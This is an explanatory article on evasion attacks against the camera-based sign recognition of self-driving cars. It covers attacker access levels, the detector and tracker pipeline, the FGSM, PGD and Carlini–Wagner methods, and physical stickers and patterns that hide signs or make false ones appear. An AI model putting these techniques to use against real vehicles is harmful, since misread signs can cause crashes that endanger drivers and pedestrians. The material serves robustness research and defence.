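# Evasion attacks on the vision models of self-driving cars: how the attacker's access to the model changes the attack

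## How a car's vision system works and what an evasion attack does to it

An evasion attack changes the input to a trained machine-learning model so that its output is wrong, but leaves the model itself unchanged. In a self-driving car, or an ordinary car with driver assistance, the input is usually a camera image. An attacker can change it by adding a faint pattern to the pixels, putting a few stickers on a road sign, or placing a poster at the roadside. The car's software may then classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign, miss it, or report a sign where there is none.

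The attacker's method depends on their access to the model. An attacker with a copy of the model can compute its gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to each pixel. Others can see only the output probabilities or only the final answer, and some have no access at all.

### One camera frame, from lens to brakes

A conventional driving system is a chain of separate programs. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, divide its vision part into four stages. Sensors record the scene, and software filters and synchronises the recordings. Machine-learning models then detect, classify and track objects, and the system exports a list of objects with positions, speeds and class labels for the planning software. In Gupta and Passerone's comparison of manufacturers' sensors, Tesla relies on eight to eleven exterior cameras, while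 Waymo's robotaxis carry thirteen cameras, four LiDAR units (laser range-finders) and six radars.

The camera matters more for traffic signs than for other objects, because a sign's message is printed on a flat plate. LiDAR can help the newest systems find a sign, but the word or number on it still has to come from the camera image. In *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026), Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm, combine the two sensors because a sign's reflective coating returns a strong laser signal. The signal helps their system find a sign at 200 metres, where it may cover only 10 × 10 pixels, and tell its front from its back. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner, 2023) concludes that sensors such as LiDAR cannot make up for a camera's errors on signs,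 which is a little too strong for these systems.

A car approaches a stop sign at 30 miles per hour, about 13 metres per second, with a camera that records 30 frames a second. Each frame goes first to a detector, a neural network that searches the whole image for objects. For each possible object, the detector returns a bounding box (a rectangle with a position, width and height), a class such as "stop sign", and a confidence between 0 and 1. It returns many more boxes than there are objects, so the software discards every box with a confidence below a threshold that the engineers chose beforehand. Where several boxes cover one object, it keeps the box with the highest confidence. With a threshold of 0.5, the software keeps a stop sign detected at 0.90 and discards a red shop awning labelled "stop sign" at 0.30. A lower threshold would mean fewer missed signs but more false ones.

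One-stage detectors recognize signs in a single pass. The best-known family, YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), predicts boxes and classes together. The term "two-stage" has two meanings, and papers do not always make clear which one they intend. In general object detection, as in *FIGhost* (2025), it refers to detectors such as Faster R-CNN, which first generate candidate regions and then classify each region and refine its box. In work on traffic signs, such as *Secure Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), it often means that one program detects the sign, the software crops that part of the image, and a separate classifier assigns the crop to a sign type. One-stage designs need less computation than two-stage designs but are usually less accurate.

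When a separate classifier reads the crop, an altered sign can cause a misclassification only if the detector still finds the sign and draws a usable box around it. The detector does not have to be a neural network. The pipeline in *Rogue Signs* (2018) found circular signs with the Hough transform, a classical geometric method for locating circles, and used a neural network only to classify the crops.

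The car rarely acts on a single frame, because a tracker links the detections of each object across successive frames into a track. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual procedure. The tracker stores a position and a velocity for each object. It predicts where the object's box should be in the next frame, matches the prediction with the new detections by how much the boxes overlap, and corrects its estimate. A new track starts only after a set number of consecutive detections, and an old one ends only after a set number of frames without a match. Jia and colleagues took these settings from earlier work, and for a camera that records 30 frames per second they are 6 frames and 60 frames. The car in the example covers less than 3 metres in 6 frames and about 27 metres in 60.

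So an attacker who wants to erase a sign that the car is already tracking has to keep it out of the detector's output for two seconds. The tracker also introduces a weakness. Jia and colleagues replaced a vehicle's correct box with one shifted slightly to the side. This gave the track a false velocity, and the track then drifted away from the real vehicle. On average, two to three attacked frames were enough to cause this.

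The planner takes the tracked objects and chooses a speed and a path, and a controller turns these into throttle, brake and steering commands. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) simulated a complete chain of this type, with a standard tracker, a lane-following planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software and a speed controller from the open driver-assistance system OpenPilot. Real planners do not act on every sign. Lazar and colleagues mark a sign as relevant only if it is within 100 metres, about 3.3 seconds away at 30 metres per second, and applies to the car's own road and direction. Some newer systems replace much of the chain with one model that outputs a trajectory directly.

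### Logits, probabilities and the label

Inside a classifier, the last layer of the network produces one number for each class. These raw values are the logits. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. If z_i is the logit of class i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

where the sum runs over all classes. Suppose a classifier knows only three signs and receives a clean picture of a stop sign:

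| Class | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 4.0 | 54.60 | 0.90 |
| Yield | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.07 |
| 80 km/h | 0.6 | 1.82 | 0.03 |

The exponentials add up to 60.90, and each probability is its exponential divided by that sum. The label, or top class, is the class with the highest probability, here "stop". In this field, "scores" usually means the probabilities.

Only the gaps between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 10 to every logit would leave them the same. The gap of 2.5 between stop and yield makes stop exp(2.5), or about 12, times as probable as yield. An attack has to close that gap. If a change to the picture lowers the stop logit to 2.7 and raises the yield logit to 2.8, the probabilities become 0.45 for stop, 0.50 for yield and 0.05 for 80 km/h, and the label changes to "yield".

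A change to the input can bring the classifier closer to an error without changing its label. Logits of 2.1, 2.0 and 0.6 give probabilities of 0.47, 0.43 and 0.10, so the top two classes are nearly tied, but the label is still "stop", as it was when that class had a probability of 0.90. An attacker can measure this progress by reading the probabilities, but not from the label alone.

A detector produces class values for every box, so the same arithmetic applies many times per frame. But many detectors convert each class value to a number between 0 and 1 separately, so the results for one box need not add up to 1.

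### What the attacker changes, and by how much

Evasion attacks take place after training, while poisoning attacks tamper with the training data before or during training so that the resulting model has a flaw. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy that Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) wrote for the US standards institute NIST, divides attacks on predictive models into evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks, according to the OECD's catalogue of AI policies. Evasion and poisoning can look much alike on the road. *FIGhost* uses fluorescent ink for a backdoor attack, in which the model has learned a hidden response to a trigger. *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024) uses a fluorescent patch for an evasion attack, which requires no tampering with the training. A defence that inspects the training data might catch the backdoor but would not detect the patch.

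Researchers limit how much an evasion attack may alter, since anyone can change a classifier's output by painting over the sign. The usual limit is the perturbation budget, written ε. If x is the original image and x′ the attacked one, the rule is

|x′_k − x_k| ≤ ε for every pixel value k.

A common choice is ε = 8/255. Image files store brightness in steps from 0 to 255, so each value may change by at most 8 steps, about 3 per cent of the range. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 such values, and the attack may change all of them at once. Other studies limit the total change instead, usually measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes (the L2 distance). This limit allows a large change in a few pixels if the rest stay nearly the same.

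Neither limit fits a sticker. An adversarial patch can change the pixels in its own area by any amount but must leave the rest of the image alone, so the attacker is limited by the patch's size and position instead. People can see the patch, though they may take it for graffiti or an advertisement. Because the limits differ, success rates for patches can't be compared directly with success rates under a pixel budget.

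Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one. In the three-sign example, an untargeted attack will usually end at "yield", the nearest wrong answer, which is 2.5 below "stop". A targeted attack towards "80 km/h" has to close a gap of 3.4 and also keep "yield" below the target. This is harder but more dangerous on a road, because a car that yields at a stop sign at least slows down. Attackers often pick a target that resembles the object. Pavlitska and colleagues describe a 2018 attack on stop signs in which Chen and colleagues chose "person" and "sports ball" because these are close to a stop sign in shape and size.

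An attack on a detector can do more than change a sign's label. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes hiding attacks, which make a detector miss a real sign, from appearing attacks, which make it report a sign that does not exist. A hiding attack has to push the confidence of every box on the sign below the threshold, from 0.90 to under 0.5 in the example, but no other class has to win. An appearing attack has to raise the confidence of at least one box above the threshold for the class the attacker wants.

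In an appearing attack, the attacker also doesn't need to touch a real sign. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) list billboards, the backs of vehicles and clothing as possible places for the pattern. They give the example of a pattern on a motorway that a car detects as a 5 km/h speed limit, which makes it brake hard in fast traffic.

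The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attack reaches its goal, and it means little unless one attempt is defined. An attempt is one image in a test on still photographs, but on a road it may be one video frame or one whole drive past the sign. To defeat the tracker that drops an object after 60 missed frames, a hiding attack must work on 60 frames in a row. If it worked on each frame with a probability of 0.98, and the frames were independent, it would work on all 60 with a probability of 0.98^60, or about 0.30. Neighbouring frames look alike, so failures cluster and the true figure is probably higher, but it can still be well below 0.98.

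The per-frame success rate can also be misleading in the other direction, because some production cars keep a detected sign in memory until they pass it. In their 2024 paper, Wang and colleagues give the example of an attack that works in half of the frames. A hiding attack with this rate has a success rate of zero over the drive, because the car needs to detect the sign in only one frame to store it. An appearing attack with the same rate succeeds for the same reason.

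### The benchmark and the early work

Much of the evidence on traffic signs comes from one collection of images, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB). Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues assembled more than 50,000 images in 43 classes for a 2011 competition, as described in *The German traffic sign recognition benchmark*. The pictures vary in distance, lighting and weather, some signs are partly hidden, and some classes have far more images than others. The images range from 15 × 15 to 250 × 250 pixels, and researchers often resize them all to 32 × 32. A sign that covers 10 × 10 pixels at 200 metres would cover 32 × 32 at roughly 60 metres with the same camera.

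Each GTSRB image shows one sign that someone has already located, so the benchmark tests only the classifier at the end of a two-stage design. An attack tested on GTSRB doesn't have to get past a detector or a tracker, and its success rate is measured per image. Pavlitska and colleagues found in 2023 that attacks on classifiers still outnumbered attacks on detectors, and that evaluations still relied mainly on GTSRB and LISA, a smaller American dataset. Several of the newer papers on detection used the Chinese dataset TT100K, which has full street scenes of 2048 × 2048 pixels.

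In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes almost invisible to people could make image classifiers fail, and in 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues showed that a single step computed from the gradient was often enough. In 2017 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign, in a pattern meant to pass for graffiti, and a small classifier with three convolutional layers labelled it a speed limit of 45. Researchers at first disagreed about whether such attacks also worked on detectors. Jiajun Lu and colleagues tested the altered stop signs on YOLO and Faster R-CNN and found that both still detected them. The same group soon fooled Faster R-CNN with its own attack, but on real roads the attack needed large changes that anyone could see.

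## What the attacker can see: gradients, probabilities, labels or nothing

In 2017, Eykholt and colleagues used stickers to attack a classifier they had trained themselves, so they could compute its gradients and work out where on the stop sign a sticker would have the most effect. Someone trying to fool another person's car usually has less access to its model.

A white-box attack uses the model's weights and gradients, a score-based attack uses its output probabilities, and a label-only attack uses only the predicted class. In a transfer attack, the attacker has no access to the target model, so they compute the attack on a surrogate model they own and hope it also works on the target.

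### What one query reveals

In one query, the attacker gives the target model one input and reads one output. Suppose the attacker slightly changes the picture of the stop sign in the three-sign example, and the stop logit falls from 4.0 to 3.9 while the other two logits stay the same. Since exp(3.9) is 49.40, the probability of "stop" falls from 0.90 to 49.40/55.70, or 0.89.

| Access | Original picture | Changed picture | What the attacker learns |
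|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Stop logit 4.0, with 3,072 derivatives | Stop logit 3.9, with 3,072 new derivatives | How to change every pixel value next |
| Probabilities | 0.90 | 0.89 | This change helped a little |
| Label | "Stop" | "Stop" | The change was not enough |
| None | No output | No output | Nothing |

A white-box attacker gets a derivative for each of the 3,072 values in a 32 × 32 colour picture from one backward pass through the network, which takes about as much computing as running the model a few more times. A score-based attacker could estimate the same derivatives by changing one value at a time, but this would take 3,073 queries, one for the original picture and one for each changed value.

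Rounding can hide small changes from a score-based attacker. If the stop logit falls only to 3.99, the probability goes from 0.8965 to 0.8956, and an interface that prints two decimals shows 0.90 both times.

A label carries much less information than class probabilities do. With 43 classes, as in GTSRB, a label carries at most log₂ 43, or about 5.4 bits, and only if all 43 answers were equally likely beforehand. An attacker who was already 99 per cent sure of reading "stop" learns about 0.014 bits when the model returns "stop". A label-only attacker learns the most from queries near the boundary between two classes, where either answer is possible. These attacks therefore usually start from a picture that the model already gets wrong.

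With a detector, what the attacker can see also depends on their goal, because the software discards boxes below the confidence threshold. An attacker who sees only the remaining boxes can watch a hiding attack lower the confidence from 0.90 towards a threshold of 0.5. But in an appearing attack they see nothing until the false sign crosses the threshold, so they can't tell a pattern that reached 0.45 from one that reached 0.05.

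### How researchers classify attackers

The 2025 edition of the NIST taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, classifies attacks as white-box, black-box or gray-box by the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data, architecture and hyperparameters. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it but may be able to query it. Gray-box attackers are in between, and may know the architecture but not the weights, or the weights but not the training data. Vassilev and colleagues divide black-box evasion into score-based attacks, including those that read the logits, and decision-based attacks, which use only the labels. They treat transfer as a separate method for attackers with restricted access.

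By these definitions, someone who copied the weights from a car's vision model but never saw its training images would have only gray-box access. Computing gradients doesn't require the training data, though, and many researchers call this attacker white-box.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues collected examples of researchers using "white-box", "gray-box" and "black-box" inconsistently. One group of researchers described a "white-box" attacker who lacked the training data, while another used "gray-box" for an attacker who knew almost everything except the training data. Some "black-box" attackers had no data for building a surrogate model, while others had models already trained for the same task. Success rates reported for two "black-box" attacks may therefore come from attackers with very different resources.

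A more detailed scheme comes from Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, who surveyed 164 attacks on image classifiers. They sorted the attacks by four properties:

| Property | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Interactive queries | None, or some before the final input |
| Feedback from each query | Label only, top-k scores, or all scores |
| Quality of the attacker's data | No, partial or complete overlap with the target's training data |
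| Quantity of the attacker's data | Too little to train a useful model, or enough |

Top-k scores are the probabilities of only the k most likely classes, which is what many commercial image services return. An attacker without queries gets no feedback, so the scheme has 24 combinations. Suya and colleagues found no published attack for 12 of them. One gap is the attacker with plenty of data that only partly resembles the target's training data, which they consider perhaps the most relevant case in practice. Someone attacking a production car would also be in this position, because they can collect many street pictures but the manufacturer's training data is private. If the surrogate and the target both learn from GTSRB, the overlap is complete, which makes the attack easier.

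More feedback has not always produced stronger published attacks. Suya and colleagues tested the case where the model returns only the top class and its probability, and allowed up to 100,000 queries to make the model output a chosen wrong label. They adapted the Square Attack, a random search that normally reads all the probabilities. Their version clearly beat the only earlier attack designed for top-k scores, but it mostly did worse than SignFlip, which uses only the label.

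An attacker with top-k access can ignore the probability and run SignFlip, so the best possible top-k attack is at least as strong as the best label-only attack. Researchers had done little work on the top-k case, and methods for full scores are hard to adapt to it. In a targeted attack, for example, the attacker can read the target class's probability only while that class is among the top k.

Access to all the probabilities makes a large difference. Suya and colleagues report that the best label-only attack succeeded 20 per cent of the time with 10,000 queries, while attacks that used all the probabilities succeeded almost every time. They report a success rate of over 30 per cent for their own top-k attack, so its ranking against label-only attacks probably depends on the query limit.

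Attackers can also reduce the number of queries they need by using models of their own. In another experiment, Suya and colleagues gave the attacker all the probabilities and four surrogate models. Without the surrogates, the Square Attack needed 2,317 queries on average. The average fell to 117 when they first prepared each picture on the surrogates and ran the Square Attack only on those that failed to transfer. Both methods succeeded on every picture.

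An attacker who can't query the target also has trouble deciding when to stop. In the transfer tests, attacks fooled the surrogates almost at once, but their success on the target kept rising long afterwards. One method's success rate rose from under 20 per cent to nearly 80 per cent when it ran for longer. Against a target trained to resist attacks, however, success peaked after about ten steps, even though results on the surrogate kept improving. An attacker who sees only the surrogate can't tell these two situations apart. These experiments used general image classifiers, so the percentages don't carry over directly to traffic signs.

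### What each level means on a car

Attackers can get the weights most easily when the software is public. Apruzzese and colleagues divide machine-learning systems into open ones, whose code anyone can read, and closed ones, whose users can inspect neither the code nor the components. They give OpenPilot as an example of an open system. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) describes a test on a 2020 Lexus with a Comma 3, a commercial device that runs OpenPilot. An attacker could study the same software on an ordinary computer before approaching the car.

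With a closed system, the attacker has to get information out of the hardware. In *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019), researchers eavesdropped on a device's memory traffic, worked out the order and size of the network's layers, and built a similar architecture. Attacks that started from this architecture succeeded much more often. The method doesn't recover the weights, so this is still gray-box access in NIST's terms.

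An attacker could also buy the same kind of car as the target. If the two run the same software, an attack that works on one should work on the other. Even if the vision model's weights are encrypted, the attacker may be able to query it as often as they like. Suya and colleagues give a similar example, a model locked in a secure part of the attacker's own processor.

With enough queries, the attacker could train a copy of the model and use the copy's gradients. This may take a lot of queries, however. Suya and colleagues cite a method that needed at least 4 million for models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes.

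Ordinary driving doesn't reveal the model's probabilities. An attacker needs a connection to the car's computers to read them, such as the debug interface that Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2026) assume in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*. A manufacturer could remove this access by locking the interface.

The dashboard gives label-only access at best. Zimmer and colleagues point out that the attacker can be a driver who watches how the dashboard displays an altered sign. But the display is the last step in the processing, so a missing sign could be due to the detector, the tracker or a rule about which signs to show. Some cars also display a speed limit only after they have passed the sign.

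The number of queries is a poor measure of an attacker's effort, because the time each query takes depends on the attacker's access. An attacker who reads the model's output from the dashboard has to drive past the sign for every query. If one pass takes 30 seconds, 10,000 queries take 83 hours of driving, not counting the time to change the sign between passes. An attacker who could feed pictures directly to a model at 20 a second, the rate at which OpenPilot processed frames in the Lexus test, would finish in a little over eight minutes.

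An attacker gets no usable output from a stranger's car that passes an altered sign. Apruzzese and colleagues call a system "invisible" when its users may not know whether anything happened, when or why. Their examples come from online services, but the term also fits a car watched from the roadside. The attacker may see the car brake but not know whether it braked for the sign, for a pedestrian or because the driver pressed the pedal.

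### Preparing the attack and carrying it out

An attacker can have much more access to the model while preparing an attack than when a car encounters it. Someone might extract the weights from their own car, use the gradients to design a pattern, and stick it to a sign weeks later. When another car approaches, they have no access to its model and, as Zimmer and colleagues note, no way to get its camera images in real time. This is still a white-box attack because the attacker used the gradients to design the pattern. But the pattern can't change from frame to frame, and it has to work at distances and in lighting that the attacker can only guess.

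Other studies assume access during the drive. *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (2019) considers an attacker who has taken over one of the car's electronic control units, the small computers that run functions such as the engine and brakes. These units communicate over the CAN bus, an internal network that doesn't authenticate messages, so a compromised unit can impersonate the camera. The attacker also knows everything about the model and can alter the images it uses to choose a steering angle.

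In the Lexus test, researchers inserted patches into the camera frames while the system was running, and the car ran into a dummy car made of PVC pipe. An attacker who controls the frames can adapt the patch to each one, which isn't possible with a sticker. The success rate of such an attack is therefore poor evidence of how well a sticker would work, even if both attackers have the gradients. An attacker with this control may not need an evasion attack, since access to the network that carries brake commands could be a simpler way to cause a crash.

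### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers seldom need gradients, because simpler methods work. In slides for a 2023 conference, they report finding no incident caused by adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. They also examined about 9,000 samples that a commercial phishing detector had been uncertain about in a single month. Most were unlike anything in the training data. Vassilev and colleagues, who put the total at 4,600, report that attackers in the remaining cases had used simple methods such as cropping, masking or blurring images.

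Similar evidence comes from face recognition. Vassilev and colleagues report that the identity service ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or showed pictures of someone else.

An attack also takes up the attackers' time. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team used the fewest queries, 320, but was the last to submit. The third-placed team needed 608 queries and submitted first. Both relied on what they knew about phishing pages. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

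This evidence doesn't rule out attackers who compute gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues write on their poster that perhaps some do, "but we cannot prove it (yet)". Incident databases contain only what people noticed and reported, and a car that misreads a sign because of a sticker designed using gradients may seem to have made an ordinary mistake.

The evidence also comes mostly from online services, where attackers make money and the defender keeps the model on its own servers. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) likewise argues that real attackers don't have the gradients of network intrusion detectors and that these systems aren't designed for outsiders to query. This is less true of cars, because an attacker can buy one and spend months examining it.

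Gradients may also matter less than the title of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper suggests. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one instead of using gradients to choose the changes. The search would be much the same but less efficient. This is an assumption about how attackers would behave.

Motive is a bigger problem for the idea that someone would attack cars this way. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) uses misread road signs as an example of an attack, but notes in a footnote that real attackers may have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars. Someone who does want to cause a crash could also remove or cover the sign. A subtle attack makes most sense for an attacker who doesn't want other drivers or the police to notice.

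*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* surveyed 271 practitioners about how they use AI. It found that the threat models for the six most studied attacks all apply in practice, but that researchers often assume the attacker has information that is rarely available.

Carlini and colleagues nevertheless recommend testing defences against an attacker who knows everything about them. They rely on Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule from military cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows its design. A defender may keep some things secret, such as an encryption key, but the secret should be easy to replace and impossible to extract through queries. The weights of a driving model fit this description badly, because a manufacturer would have to retrain and test the model to replace them, and the car's owner may be able to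 copy its behaviour. Secrecy can still help as one measure among several. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) objects mostly to systems that use it as their main protection.

Worst-case tests are also useful when nobody is attacking. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of finding the failure, while a deliberate search might find it quickly. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each recording 30 frames a second, records a billion frames in less than an hour.

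A white-box test also sets limits on the results of other attacks. Suppose a classifier still gets 45 per cent of pictures right under a white-box attack, a figure called its robust accuracy. The true worst case can only be the same or lower, because a better attack might exist, as *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) explains for language models. Attackers with less information should leave the accuracy at 45 per cent or higher, so a manufacturer can use one test to cover many possible attackers, provided that they can change the input only in the ways the test allowed.

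The second limit holds only if the white-box attack is strong. Some defences make gradients useless to the attacker but leave the model's errors in place. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports attacks that got around seven of nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. Carlini and colleagues note that an attacker can sometimes recover the hidden gradients by sending inputs to the model and reading only the labels. A model with such a defence can therefore do well in a standard gradient test and still fail against an attacker who sees only labels.

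## Attacks that use the model's gradients

The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel value in one step to raise the model's error as far as it can within a fixed perturbation budget. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps towards the same goal. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label, without a fixed budget.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

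Engineers train a classifier by adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the model gives the correct class. For the clean stop sign, p_y is 0.90 and the loss is 0.11. If p_y fell to 0.45, the loss would rise to 0.80. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture to increase the loss.

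Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) by treating the loss L as a straight line close to the original picture. If g_k is the derivative of the loss with respect to pixel value k, and δ_k is the change to that value, then

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σ_k g_k δ_k.

Each pixel value has its own term in the sum, so the attacker can choose each change separately. With a limit of ε on every change, the term g_k δ_k is largest when δ_k is +ε where the derivative is positive and −ε where it is negative. The attacked picture is therefore

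x′ = x + ε · sign(g).

Every value with a nonzero derivative moves by the full budget, even if its derivative is tiny. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the label they want and subtracts the sign instead of adding it.

A simple linear model shows why such small changes are enough. Suppose that the gap between the stop and yield logits is a weighted sum of the 3,072 values in a 32 × 32 colour picture, that every weight is either +0.03 or −0.03, and that no other class matters. The attacker lowers each value that has a positive weight by 8/255 and raises each value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change takes 0.03 × 8/255, or about 0.00094, off the gap. Together they take off

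3,072 × 0.03 × 8/255 ≈ 2.9.

The attack lowers the gap from 2.5 on the clean picture to −0.4, so the label changes to "yield". A budget of 7/255 would also have been just enough to change it.

If the attacker picked the signs at random, most of the changes would cancel out. The typical total would be √3,072 × 0.00094, or about 0.05, which is 55 times smaller and far too small to change the label. So a classifier can tolerate camera noise of a given strength and still fail against a deliberate pattern of the same strength.

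Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the attack's total effect on the output also grows in proportion to the number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel stays the same. With the same weights, a 64 × 64 picture would let the attacker move the gap by 11.6, while random signs would move it by only 0.10.

For a linear model like this one, FGSM finds the worst possible change within the budget. When Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, a budget of a quarter of the brightness range raised the error rate from 1.6 to 99 per cent. Driving models are not linear, and researchers disagree somewhat about how far the linear explanation extends to them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a network's output bends more often along the FGSM direction than along a random one, and presents this as evidence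 against the linear explanation. But *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) followed the straight line from a clean picture to an attacked one and found that the target class's logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. The two results are compatible if the output has many small bends but keeps the same general direction.

FGSM needs only one gradient, so researchers use it when speed matters, for example to produce attacked pictures during training. But the gradient describes the loss at the starting point, and the full step may go past the region where it is accurate. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites FGSM error rates of about 63 to 69 per cent on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, for budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. A budget 16 times as large therefore raised the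 error rate by only a few percentage points.

### Many small steps: projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) avoids the problem by recomputing the gradient after each small step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start from a random point within the budget and repeat the update

x^(t+1) = Π( x^t + α · sign(∇L(x^t)) ).

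Here x^t is the picture after t steps, α is the step size, and ∇L(x^t) is the gradient of the loss at that picture. The projection Π moves any value that exceeds the budget back to the nearest allowed value. The software also keeps each value within the valid brightness range.

If a pixel value is 100 on the scale from 0 to 255, a budget of 8 lets it range from 92 to 108. With a step size of 2, if the random start puts the value at 105 and the gradient is positive twice, the first step takes it to 107. The second would take it to 109, so the projection sets it to 108. By then the other 3,071 values have also changed, and the gradient for this pixel may have become negative, in which case the next step takes it back to 106. FGSM would have moved the value from 100 to 108 in its single step.

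Mądry and colleagues used these settings with seven steps on CIFAR-10, so each attacked picture required seven gradients instead of one. On a network they had trained to resist attacks, accuracy was 56.1 per cent under FGSM, 50.0 per cent under seven steps of PGD and 45.8 per cent under twenty. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated the network's accuracy under attack by about ten points.

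PGD could still miss a picture with a much higher loss elsewhere within the budget. To check this, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several test pictures. The runs ended far apart from each other but with nearly the same loss and no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find pictures with a much higher loss than PGD does.

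The conjecture needs some qualification because PGD's strength depends on its settings. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) showed that with a fixed step size, the loss usually stops rising after a few iterations, so running the attack for 1,000 steps doesn't make it strong if the step size is wrong.

### The smallest change: Carlini–Wagner

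FGSM and PGD test whether there is a wrong answer within a given budget. The Carlini–Wagner attack measures how far away the nearest one is. For a target class t, it minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), with f(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} z_i − z_t , −κ ).

The first term is the squared L2 size of the change. In the second, f measures how far the target's logit is below the highest other logit, and the constant c sets the term's weight. For the clean stop sign and the target "80 km/h", f is 4.0 − 0.6 = 3.4. When κ is 0, f reaches its minimum as soon as the target's logit equals the highest other logit. When κ is 1, the attack continues until the target's logit is 1 higher, which makes the target about 2.7 times as probable as the next most probable class.

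If c is too small, the attack barely changes the picture and fails, and if c is too large, the change is bigger than necessary. Carlini and Wagner used binary search to find a good value, trying 20 values for each picture with up to 10,000 optimisation steps per value. This takes up to 200,000 gradients per picture, although 1,000 steps per value usually worked nearly as well. To keep every pixel value between 0 and 1, as a valid picture requires, they replaced it with ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimised over w.

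In the linear example, the smallest change that closes the gap of 2.5 moves every value by 6.9 brightness steps. Its L2 size is 1.50, compared with 1.74 for FGSM at 8/255. The difference is small because all the weights in the example are the same size. In a real network the weights vary in size, so the Carlini–Wagner attack can concentrate the change on the pixels that affect the output most.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f, and the cross-entropy, which earlier researchers had often used, performed worst. When the model is confident, small changes to the picture hardly affect the cross-entropy. In one of their tests, its average gradient was about one millionth near the original picture and one half near the attacked one, so a value of c large enough to start the attack was far too large to finish it well. The gap between logits changes more evenly, so one value of c can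 work throughout.

Carlini and Wagner's method is useful for measuring how close a model is to an error and for testing defences. On an ImageNet network, it produced wrong labels while changing each pixel value by at most one brightness step. Changes that small would be of little use to an attacker who has to print a pattern and stick it on a sign, because the printer and camera alter the picture by more than that. The attacker would need a larger κ to leave a margin for error.

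### Why detectors need different losses

A classifier gives one set of logits per picture, but a detector gives one for every candidate box. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes YOLO v2, which divides the picture into 19 × 19 cells and predicts five boxes in each, or 1,805 in all. Each box has a position and size, an objectness score (the probability that it contains any object) and a probability for each of 80 classes. The confidence of a box is its objectness multiplied by its highest class probability, so a box with an objectness of 0.95 and a probability of 0.95 for "stop sign" has a confidence of 0.90.

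A hiding attack has to push every box on the sign below the detection threshold. Eykholt and colleagues therefore used the highest stop-sign probability over all boxes in all cells as the loss and minimised it until it fell below the threshold. When a different box becomes the highest, the next gradient acts on that box. The sign also moves from cell to cell as the car approaches, so the pattern has to work in many cells. This is one reason why stickers designed for a classifier that is given a neat crop of the sign, like those in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), can fail against a detector.

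The attacker's goal determines what the loss should measure:

| Goal | What the attack changes | When it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding | Lowers the objectness or the "stop sign" probability | Every box on the sign is below the threshold |
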